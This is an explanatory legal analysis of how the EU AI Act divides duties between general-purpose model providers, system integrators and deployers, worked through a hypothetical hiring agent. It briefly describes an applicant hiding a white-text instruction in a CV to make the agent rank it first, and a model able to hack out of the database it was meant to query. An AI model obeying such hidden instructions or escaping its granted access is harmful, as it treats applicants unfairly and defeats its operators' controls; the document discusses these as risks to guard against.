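# Gaps between the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and its duties on the systems built from them

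## What the AI Act asks of model providers, system providers and deployers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Two sets of duties matter for most current products. The first applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, which are large trained networks that can write text, produce code and perform many other tasks. The second applies to companies that turn these models into AI systems, or working applications, and to organisations that use those applications.

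An application may combine several models from different developers with software tools that let the models fetch information and act. Several companies then share the work of keeping it safe, and each has to examine only what the Act assigns to it. Whether some risks are no company's responsibility therefore depends on what each company must examine, which harms it must look for, when, and by what standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended some of these details and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

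### How the Act came to have two sets of rules

The European Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, checks it against the requirements for that use, affixes the CE mark and may then sell it throughout the Union. This method suits a product such as a lift or a pressure cooker, whose maker knows what it is for. How strictly the Act treats an AI system likewise depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

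A model that can draft contracts, write software and summarise CVs has no intended purpose in that sense. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that lawmakers introduced separate rules for general-purpose models only later in the negotiations. According to European Sources Online, an index of EU documents, the Council (the member states' governments) adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The rules for models went into their own chapter, Chapter V. The requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, still start from intended purpose.

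Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act rests on three assumptions that are harder to sustain for autonomous agents: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides cleanly among the companies involved. They accept that these assumptions may be workable for conventional AI. How far the assumptions fail for newer products depends on what the duties cover.

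### The parties, and a hiring agent

Article 3 of the Act defines the parties. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that builds a system only for its own use is also a provider, because such use counts as putting the system into service. The term covers two different kinds of business, called model providers and system providers here. A system provider that builds an AI model into its product is also a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or someone else's. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

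These roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold several. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the model provider and the system provider can be different firms and that duties may apply at both levels. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, cites an example from the Commission's transparency guidelines in which an organisation that develops a generative system in-house and then uses it to make deepfakes is both provider and deployer.

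Suppose a company, the integrator, sells employers an AI agent for filling vacancies. The Act doesn't define agents; here the term means an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools with limited human supervision. The integrator bought or downloaded the agent's main parts. A systemic-risk model (one in the most capable class, whose provider has extra duties) plans the work, compares candidates and writes the shortlist. A smaller open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, extracts qualifications and dates from CVs. A database connector from a third company lets the agent read the employer's applicant records and write scores back into them. A private employer buys the finished agent and uses it to decide whom to interview.

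The two model developers are model providers, the integrator is both a system provider and a downstream provider, and the employer is a deployer. The connector's supplier is harder to classify. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and software that only carries queries and results back and forth probably doesn't infer anything. If so, its supplier is not a provider under either the model rules or the system rules, and the Act applies to it only through the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

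The integrator might in theory also become a model provider by retraining one of the models on CVs. The European Commission's questions and answers on the model duties set the threshold at more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the smaller model took 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort), the integrator would have to use over 10^24 more to retrain it, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Even then, it would need to document only its own changes and the new training data.

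### When the heavier duties apply

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to models "with systemic risk". The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks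 after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the phrase suggests. In an older set of answers, the European Commission described it as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with equivalent impact. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products built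 on it.

Unlike models, systems are classified under Article 6, which makes a system high-risk by one of two routes. The product route covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The use route covers systems intended for the purposes listed in Annex III, including employment, education and access to credit.

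The hiring agent counts as high-risk because of its use. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, lists CV screening and interview scoring among the typical employment cases. Article 6 makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, such as putting all CVs into one format. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must also register the system. However, the exception does not cover Annex III systems that profile people, including those that score applicants on their likely performance at work.

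Under the Commission's checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the provider first determines whether its product is an AI system and what intended purpose it has specified. The classification does not depend on training compute, so even a system running on the weakest model available is high-risk if the provider intends it for recruitment.

### The duties side by side

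Article 53 sets out the duties of all model providers, and Article 55 sets out the extra duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission summarises in its answers. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12), instructions (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). It must also have a quality management system (Article 17). Deployers are responsible for their own use under Article 26 and, in some cases, Article 27.

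| Duty | Object examined | Harms that count | When | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model provider: documentation (Art. 53) | The model, its training and its evaluation results | None in particular; the documents inform authorities and system providers | Up to date throughout the model's life | Minimum contents in Annexes XI and XII |
| Systemic-risk model provider: evaluation (Art. 55) | The model | Systemic risks | From the moment the model qualifies | Standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing |
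| Systemic-risk model provider: risk assessment and mitigation (Art. 55) | Sources of risk in the model's development, marketing and use | Systemic risks at Union level | From the moment the model qualifies | No numerical limit; Code of Practice or another adequate means |
| Systemic-risk model provider: incident reporting (Art. 55) | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Relevant information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
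| Systemic-risk model provider: cybersecurity (Art. 55) | The model and its physical infrastructure | Theft, misuse, widespread effects of malfunction | From the moment the model qualifies | "Adequate" protection |
| System provider: risk management (Art. 9) | The system in its intended purpose and under foreseeable misuse | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Whole life of the system, with tests before sale | Acceptable residual risk; metrics and thresholds set in advance |
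| System provider: data (Art. 10) | Training, validation and testing data | Bias that harms health, safety or rights, or leads to unlawful discrimination | During development | Relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose |
| System provider: records (Arts. 11 and 12) | The system's design and its operation | Any that bear on compliance | Documents before sale, logs during use | Contents in Annex IV; automatic logging |
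| System provider: instructions (Art. 13) | What the deployer needs to know | Risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | On supply of the system | Concise, complete, correct and clear |
| System provider: human oversight (Art. 14) | The means by which people supervise the system | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | In the design, for the whole period of use | Effective oversight by people |
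| System provider: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | The system's performance and its resistance to attack | Errors, faults and attacks | Throughout the life of the system | An "appropriate" level |
| System provider: quality management (Art. 17) | The provider's own organisation | Failure to comply | Continuously | In proportion to size, without loss of rigour |
| Deployer: use and monitoring (Art. 26) | The system in the deployer's operations | Harm to health, safety or rights; serious incidents | During use | The provider's instructions |
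| Some deployers: rights assessment (Art. 27) | The deployer's process and the people it affects | Harm to fundamental rights | Before first use, with updates | Questionnaire template from the AI Office |

In the hiring example, the large developer has every duty in the first five rows, while the developer of the smaller model may have almost none. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public and they pose no systemic risk. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the Commission adds that the developer may not monetise the model. If the smaller model qualifies, its developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but does not have to provide documents to the integrator.

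Risk management under Article 9 is the integrator's central duty. The integrator must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks when customers use the agent as intended, and must evaluate those that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse to include departures from the intended purpose that result from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". Article 9 covers only risks that can reasonably be mitigated or eliminated through the design of the high-risk system or through adequate technical information. The integrator may be able to do little by design about a risk that comes from the training of a bought-in model, though it can sometimes filter the model's output or warn the employer.

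Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure for either. The integrator must set its metrics and probability thresholds before it tests. For the hiring agent, it might set a maximum difference between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, then test whether the agent stays within it. Systemic-risk assessment has no set figure either, but the model provider can follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The corresponding detail for systems is to come from harmonised European standards, which are late.

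Article 10 is awkward to apply to products built on bought-in models. It requires training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose, but the integrator trained neither model. Paragraph 1 applies the full data requirements to high-risk systems "which make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", while paragraph 6 limits the duty to testing data where a system does not use such techniques. The wording does not make clear which paragraph governs an integrator that buys a finished model. If paragraph 1 does, the integrator must vouch for data it has probably never seen. If paragraph 6 does, it need only assemble a sound set of test CVs, and nobody has to check whether the original training data were representative for recruitment. The model provider does not have to check in either case, since its data duties are to describe the data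 and respect copyright.

Cybersecurity has a different meaning in each set of rules. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine Articles 15 and 55 together and find legal shortcomings in both. The large model's provider must above all protect the model from theft and tampering, while the integrator must ensure that the agent withstands poisoned data, inputs crafted to mislead it and breaches of confidentiality. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in white text at the foot of a CV, telling the agent to rank that CV first. Article 15 makes the integrator responsible for ensuring that the agent resists this trick. The model provider must also carry out adversarial testing, but for systemic risks, and one promoted CV hardly qualifies as one. The model provider's four extra duties do not include accuracy. Under the Omnibus,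 an agent that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's conditions is now deemed to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

Under Article 16, the integrator must put the agent through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system before selling it. Smaller companies may submit the technical documentation on a simplified form and scale their quality management to their size.

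The employer's duties depend heavily on the integrator's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to cover the agent's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that may lead to risks, and the measures for human oversight. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the agent, monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use" and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the instructions don't cover how the two models behave together, a diligent employer has no particular reason to watch for it. Still, an employer with reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend its use and inform the integrator or distributor and the national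 market surveillance authority.

The Act also gives people affected by the agent some protection. The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Applicants may also ask for an explanation of an individual decision, a right listed in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online reproduction of the law. An ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket chain, does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. That duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A city council that bought the same agent would therefore have to describe its hiring process, the groups likely to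 be affected and the specific harms they face, and notify the authority of the results.

### Capabilities on one side, intended purpose on the other

The large model's provider assesses whether any of the model's capabilities could cause harm on a European scale, while the integrator assesses whom the agent could hurt in the use it is sold for. Both approaches are sensible, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same defect.

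If the large model tends to score candidates lower for a gap in their employment history, it would disadvantage mothers in particular. For the integrator, this clearly falls under Article 9 as a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights in the system's intended use. It is doubtful whether the model provider must treat it as a systemic risk. Discrimination can concern fundamental rights, and a bias in a widely used model can spread through many products. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models may well show the same bias. A strict reading of "specific" therefore excludes the bias from the systemic-risk assessment, while a looser one includes it on the grounds that the reach of the most advanced models makes it dangerous.

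The difficulty also arises in the other direction. If the large model can hack well enough to break out of the database it was meant to query, its provider has to assess that skill as a possible systemic risk. The integrator has to assess it only so far as it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights through the hiring agent, and only so far as design or information can help. For instance, the integrator could give the connector read-only access to most of the records. To see the need for that, it has to know what the model can do, and the model provider has that information. Article 53 therefore obliges model providers to give system providers enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum that this documentation must contain.

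The two sets of rules overlap in part. The Commission counts the use of a model among the possible sources of systemic risk, and the documents for downstream providers must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses. A system provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, not just the uses it advertises. But the two assessments have different starting points and must cover different harms. Neither starts from a particular combination of models and tools. The integrator's assessment comes closest, because the combination is its product, but Article 9 applies only if the product's intended purpose makes it high-risk.

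### Systems that are not high-risk

Everything in the integrator's column, from risk management to quality management, depends on that classification. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. If the integrator sold the same combination of models and connector as an office assistant for scheduling and correspondence, and its instructions and advertising didn't mention recruitment, it would not have to carry out an Article 9 assessment or supply Article 13 instructions. The large model's provider would still have all its duties, since these do not depend on what customers build. If an employer then used the assistant to screen applicants, Article 25 could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system.

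Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. The Omnibus added bans on AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. For providers, these bans extend beyond systems intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks the law if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The legislature thus wrote a test based on what systems can do, but only for these two kinds of output, and left the high-risk classification as it was.

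Article 50 requires transparency. For example, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the article does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so the duty to inform rests with the people who build and use systems. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, the knowledge needed to work with AI sensibly. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, and the article states that they do not have to guarantee a specific level in any individual. None of these rules obliges the seller of the office assistant to assess what its two models and the connector might do together.

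### When the duties apply

The Act takes effect in stages under Article 113, and the Omnibus pushed the high-risk stages back.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; transparency under Article 50 |
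| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on intimate and child abuse material; marking of output by older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The recitals of the Omnibus, which give the legislature's reasons, attribute the heavier than expected burden on companies to delays in the technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up the national bodies meant to supervise and certify them. There was no comparable delay for model providers. During the first year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, offered to work with signatories of the Code of Practice and to treat incomplete compliance as good faith. That year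 has ended, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The same ceiling will apply to most breaches by system providers and deployers once their duties begin.

The Act's duties on models take effect before its duties on the systems built from them. In December 2026, the provider of the hiring agent's large model must already evaluate that model for systemic risks or risk a fine. The integrator can keep selling the agent for another year before the Act requires it to assess the agent's effects on applicants.

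## The case that the existing rules already cover combined systems

The European Commission and several law firms argue that products such as the hiring agent already meet the Act's definitions and so need no legal category of their own. On their reading, the rules for models apply to the model inside the agent, and the rules for systems apply to the finished product. They therefore treat the company that assembles and sells the product as the provider of the whole, responsible for whatever its parts do together.

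### Agents under the existing definitions

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions of models and systems "sufficient to cover AI agents". It explains why in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the AI Act Service Desk, which helps companies apply the law. The Commission says that people use the word "agent" inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, for example by calling a function in another program. Such a product typically contains a general-purpose model. It usually also has some form of interface, which is one of the components that make a model into a system under recital 97.

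The existing rules impose duties at both the model and the system level. A model's autonomy and use of tools can affect the Commission's decision on whether it poses systemic risk, and signatories of the Code of Practice have to consider how their models may behave in agents. For systems, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to every agent, and the Commission notes that a provider may need to build safeguards into the product to comply. An agent that talks to people or generates content falls under Article 50, and one with a high-risk purpose will fall under all of Chapter III.

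A separate category for agents would also require a line between agents and other AI, a line the Commission describes as blurry and still evolving. Companies could stay outside the category by giving a product slightly less autonomy. The Act's definition of an AI system avoids this problem because it covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy".

This establishes that the Act applies to agents. The Commission is more cautious about whether the Act's duties are adequate for them. It calls its thinking preliminary and adds that the AI Office will consider further strategies if needed. The Office has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

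### The company that assembles the parts

A company can be a system provider without training any model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, lists several ways an organisation that did none of the original development can take on a provider's duties. These include creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, and using a general-purpose tool for such a purpose. An employer that builds its own screening agent from a bought-in model is therefore in much the same position as the integrator. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* applies this reasoning to products with several agents, which companies must assess from end to end.

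The assembler is also best placed to do the work. It chose the models, wrote their instructions and decided which records the agent may read and change, and it can run the whole product before selling it. Suppose the smaller model leaves the field for a degree blank whenever it doesn't recognise a foreign university, and the larger model treats a blank as "no degree". Each model may behave exactly as documented, and the harm to applicants arises only when the two are combined. The assembler could find the problem by running a few dozen test CVs through the product. The models' developers would have no reason to run that test, and may not know of each other.

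### One purpose, one system

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". If the components together serve a use listed in Annex III, the whole system is high-risk.

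The Commission says the rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, a provider could split a screening product into one module that extracts data, another that compares the data with the job description and a third that sorts the results, and then claim that no single module is high-risk. The Commission also applies the rule to agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if the actions or components together serve an intended high-risk purpose. If the hiring agent called a second agent to summarise an applicant's references and used the summary in its ranking, the two agents would be one system.

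The rule also restricts the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider of an Annex III system can claim it on any of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, or prepares for a later assessment. The Commission reads these grounds narrowly because the high-risk rules protect fundamental rights. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not. Under paragraphs 75 and 90, a module that would qualify on its own loses the exemption if it belongs to a combined system that influences the decision.

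Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. If the provider puts a separable function into service independently and it contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose, it is outside the high-risk class and needs no exemption. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out.

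The draft is inconsistent on how far the exemption extends to agents. Paragraph 90 denies it to a module of a combined system that influences decisions, "or" to one that is part of complex interconnected systems such as agentic ones. Read literally, the second half removes the exemption from every module of an agent, including the separable ones that paragraph 76 would exempt. Paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, which concerns uses that involve natural persons. The Commission probably meant paragraph 75, with its conditions. This inconsistency matters because an agent often has several small routine functions besides its main one.

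### The hiring agent as one system

The Commission's recruitment examples show that a function's classification can depend on what the function is connected to. In the table below, the middle column gives the Commission's classification of each function as a separate product, and the right-hand column applies paragraphs 75 and 76 to the same function inside the hiring agent.

| Function | As a separate product | Inside the hiring agent |
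|---|---|---|
| Organising information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | High-risk, because the ranking uses the information |
| Scoring and ranking applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Confirming a professional licence in an official register | Exempt | High-risk if the result affects the ranking |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt | Probably exempt if it remains separable |
| Acknowledging applications by email | Exempt | Probably exempt if it remains separable |

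The smaller model's work corresponds to the first row. A product that only extracted qualifications and dates from CVs and filed them for recruiters would be exempt. In the agent, the larger model uses those data to rank applicants, so the extraction has the same status as the ranking. Interview scheduling could lose its exemption in the same way if, for instance, the agent lowered the scores of applicants who were slow to accept an appointment.

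The employer's freedom to overrule the agent does not affect whether the system is high-risk, because human oversight does not change what the system is for. In the Commission's example of a ranking tool, recruiters can review and override the results, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The ranking would also lose the Article 6(3) exemption because it profiles applicants, as recruitment systems usually do, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

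In another of the Commission's examples, a product that writes job descriptions is exempt if it only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into text. If it also evaluates CVs against a description it created and recommends candidates on that basis, it is high-risk. The provider cannot claim the exemption for the writing function alone.

The database connector probably isn't an AI system, so it isn't one of the "several AI systems" in the rule. It is still a component of the agent, and the integrator has to consider it under Article 9, for example by checking whether the agent can write one applicant's score into another applicant's record.

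The integrator sells the agent as one product for recruitment, so it would be a single high-risk system even without paragraph 75. The paragraph matters more if the integrator splits the agent into a CV reader and a ranking tool, gives each its own instructions and advertises them for use together. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion welcomes the draft for preventing this kind of artificial splitting. He reads it as requiring providers to classify a system by how it actually functions and by the combined effect of its parts.

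### General-purpose systems and disclaimers

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by leaving recruitment out of its instructions or by prohibiting it in the terms of service. The general part of the European Commission's draft addresses both tactics. If a provider presents a system as useful across a broad range of contexts and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A prohibition in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote the prohibited use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

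Under this rule, the integrator's office assistant isn't high-risk as long as every description of it covers only scheduling and correspondence. If the integrator advertises the assistant as suitable for any office task, it would have to exclude recruitment explicitly or comply with Chapter III. Not mentioning recruitment wouldn't be enough, because screening applicants is an office task that the assistant could foreseeably perform.

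This helps the defenders considerably because it makes a system's capabilities relevant to its purpose, but it is open to legal challenge. Article 3 defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable uses outside that purpose as misuse. The Commission draws the same distinction two paragraphs earlier in the draft. A provider could argue that a use its materials never mention is at most foreseeable misuse, which does not make a system high-risk. The Commission's best answer is probably that advertising a product for every use counts as specifying all of those uses.

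### The force of a draft

The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation was due to close on 23 June 2026, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives a later closing date of 23 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November, so the consultation had not yet changed the draft, including its single-system rule. The Commission has finished its guidelines on transparency under Article 50, which appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

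Defenders reply that companies will follow the guidelines anyway. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the guidelines to become a benchmark for the national market surveillance authorities. These authorities can examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, order the provider to correct the classification, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke adds that customers won't buy a system if they disagree with the provider about its classification. An employer has its own duties if the hiring agent is high-risk, so it has good reason to check the provider's classification.

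This reply is convincing for the hiring agent, whose status follows from the Act itself. It is weaker where the Commission goes beyond the Act's wording. For example, the Act's Annex I route refers to products that need a third-party conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke points out that the Commission would also include products whose manufacturers assess conformity themselves, if they must apply harmonised standards in doing so. A manufacturer with enough at stake might well ask a court to reject that reading. Companies could also challenge the rule on disclaimers, and paragraph 75 where it joins products that companies sell separately.

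The transitional rules limit the coverage further. Legal 500 explains that the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the integrator launched the hiring agent before 2 December 2027 and then left the design alone, a private employer could keep using it without an Article 9 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. Defenders can fairly reply that few AI products stay unchanged for long. Replacing the large model with its successor may well be a significant change in design, but the Commission's draft gives no test for this.

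### From classification to responsibility

Paragraph 75 treats a combination as a single system only "for the purpose of high-risk classification". The Commission limits the entire draft to that subject and promises other guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. It is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which governs responsibilities along the value chain. The Commission has therefore not yet explicitly drawn Gowling WLG's conclusion that responsibility sits across the full system.

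Defenders answer that the other duties follow from the classification. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the high-risk AI system, so if that system is the whole combination, the provider's risk management, testing and instructions must cover the whole combination. It would be odd to classify several parts as one system because they act together, and then let the provider assess each part separately. This is the more natural reading of the Act, particularly as Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The integrator can also ask its suppliers for help under the written agreements that Article 25 requires.

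The argument holds for the hiring agent because one company sells it as one product, and one assessment must cover all its parts. The argument is weaker where no company sells the combination. If an employer connects a CV reader from one vendor to a ranking tool from another, the pair appears to be a single high-risk system under paragraph 75. Whether the employer has then become the system's provider, or is still the deployer of two separate products, is a matter for the guidelines on Article 25.

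The classification also does not specify how thoroughly the integrator should test its two models together. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the delayed harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management. Data Protection Report noted in May that a standard on risk management was available as a draft for public comment. Until the risk management standard is final, the integrator has to decide for itself how much testing of the combination is enough.

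### Combined systems without a high-risk purpose

The single-system rule has consequences only if the combination serves a high-risk purpose. A company could use the same two models and a similar connector to build a purchasing agent that compares suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. The agent could pay a fraudulent invoice or repeatedly order the wrong goods, but purchasing is not among the uses in Annex III. The test of influence on an individual decision also fits hiring, credit and public benefits better than it fits an agent that does damage through its own actions.

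Defenders can reply that the legislature intended this result. The Commission describes the high-risk list as targeted and proportionate, and says it spares most AI systems in the listed areas an unnecessary burden. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add new uses. Meanwhile, the prohibitions in Article 5 and, where relevant, the transparency duties in Article 50 apply to a purchasing agent, and the provider of its large model keeps its own duties. A general-purpose assistant that can also do the purchasing will count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses.

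These are good reasons for not treating every combined system like a hiring agent, but they don't show that anyone has to assess the purchasing agent as a combination. A series of wrong payments at one company would rarely qualify as a systemic risk, so the model provider would seldom have to examine it. Article 7 also lets the Commission add uses to the list only within the eight areas already in Annex III, and purchasing is not one of them. Defenders of the existing rules must therefore argue that a compulsory assessment of such agents would cost more than it is worth. They may be right, but that depends on how often combined systems fail and how much harm they do, and the Act's definitions provide no evidence on either.

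## The case that some risks have no responsible party

The AI Act requires no one to assess the purchasing agent as a combination, even though it can pay a fraudulent invoice. Defenders of the existing rules regard such cases as an acceptable drawback of a targeted law. Critics blame the Act's basic design, a view that Gardhouse and colleagues have developed furthest. They argue that the Act attaches its duties to separate artefacts, while an agent's risks depend largely on what surrounds it. They also argue that knowledge and control are spread over so many companies that none of them sees the whole.

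### Artefacts and their surroundings

Gardhouse and colleagues use "artifact-centric" regulation to mean rules that attach to a model or a system. Such rules assume that a company can identify and reduce risks in the artefact itself. But what an agent does depends on where it works, which tools it can call and what permissions it has. In one trial by the AI company Anthropic, an agent ran a vending machine fairly well in the company's own offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices.

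Suppose a company buys the office assistant described earlier and lets it read staff calendars. The company later connects it to a payment interface so that it can settle expense claims. The assistant can now lose the company money, but its legal class is unchanged, because the underlying model's training compute is the same and settling expenses is not a use listed in Annex III. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that in such cases the risk increases without any increase in duties.

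This objection is strong against the way the Act classifies systems but weaker against the duties that follow from classification, because the provider of a high-risk system must also assess the system's surroundings, such as the hiring agent's permission to change applicant records.

Gardhouse and colleagues point to two American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which instead base duties on the characteristics of the developer. This avoids the problem of classifying each artefact. They concede that these laws cover only large developers and may miss a capable agent from a small company. They would rather have regulators look at the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape an agent's behaviour.

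In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026), who served on a working group for the Code of Practice, argues more radically that risk assessment of the Article 9 kind fails for general agents however the law divides the work. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to show which risks to look for, but any narrower purpose would misdescribe a product whose value lies in doing whatever the user needs. Foreseeable misuse is just as hard to list, since an agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated. The provider also cannot rely on fixed probabilities of harm, because the agent changes its own circumstances whenever it sends an email or starts a transaction.

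If Faroldi is right, even a company that built every part itself could not carry out the assessment. Faroldi makes an exception for agents that work in a closed setting, where an assessor can estimate how likely the agent is to break defined constraints. The hiring agent, with one task and one database, comes fairly close to this. A general assistant does not, but it can still count as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Article 9 would then apply to the kind of product where it works worst on Faroldi's account.

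### Many hands

The phrase "many hands" is older than AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that when many people and organisations contribute to a computer system, it is hard to say who should answer for the harm the system causes.

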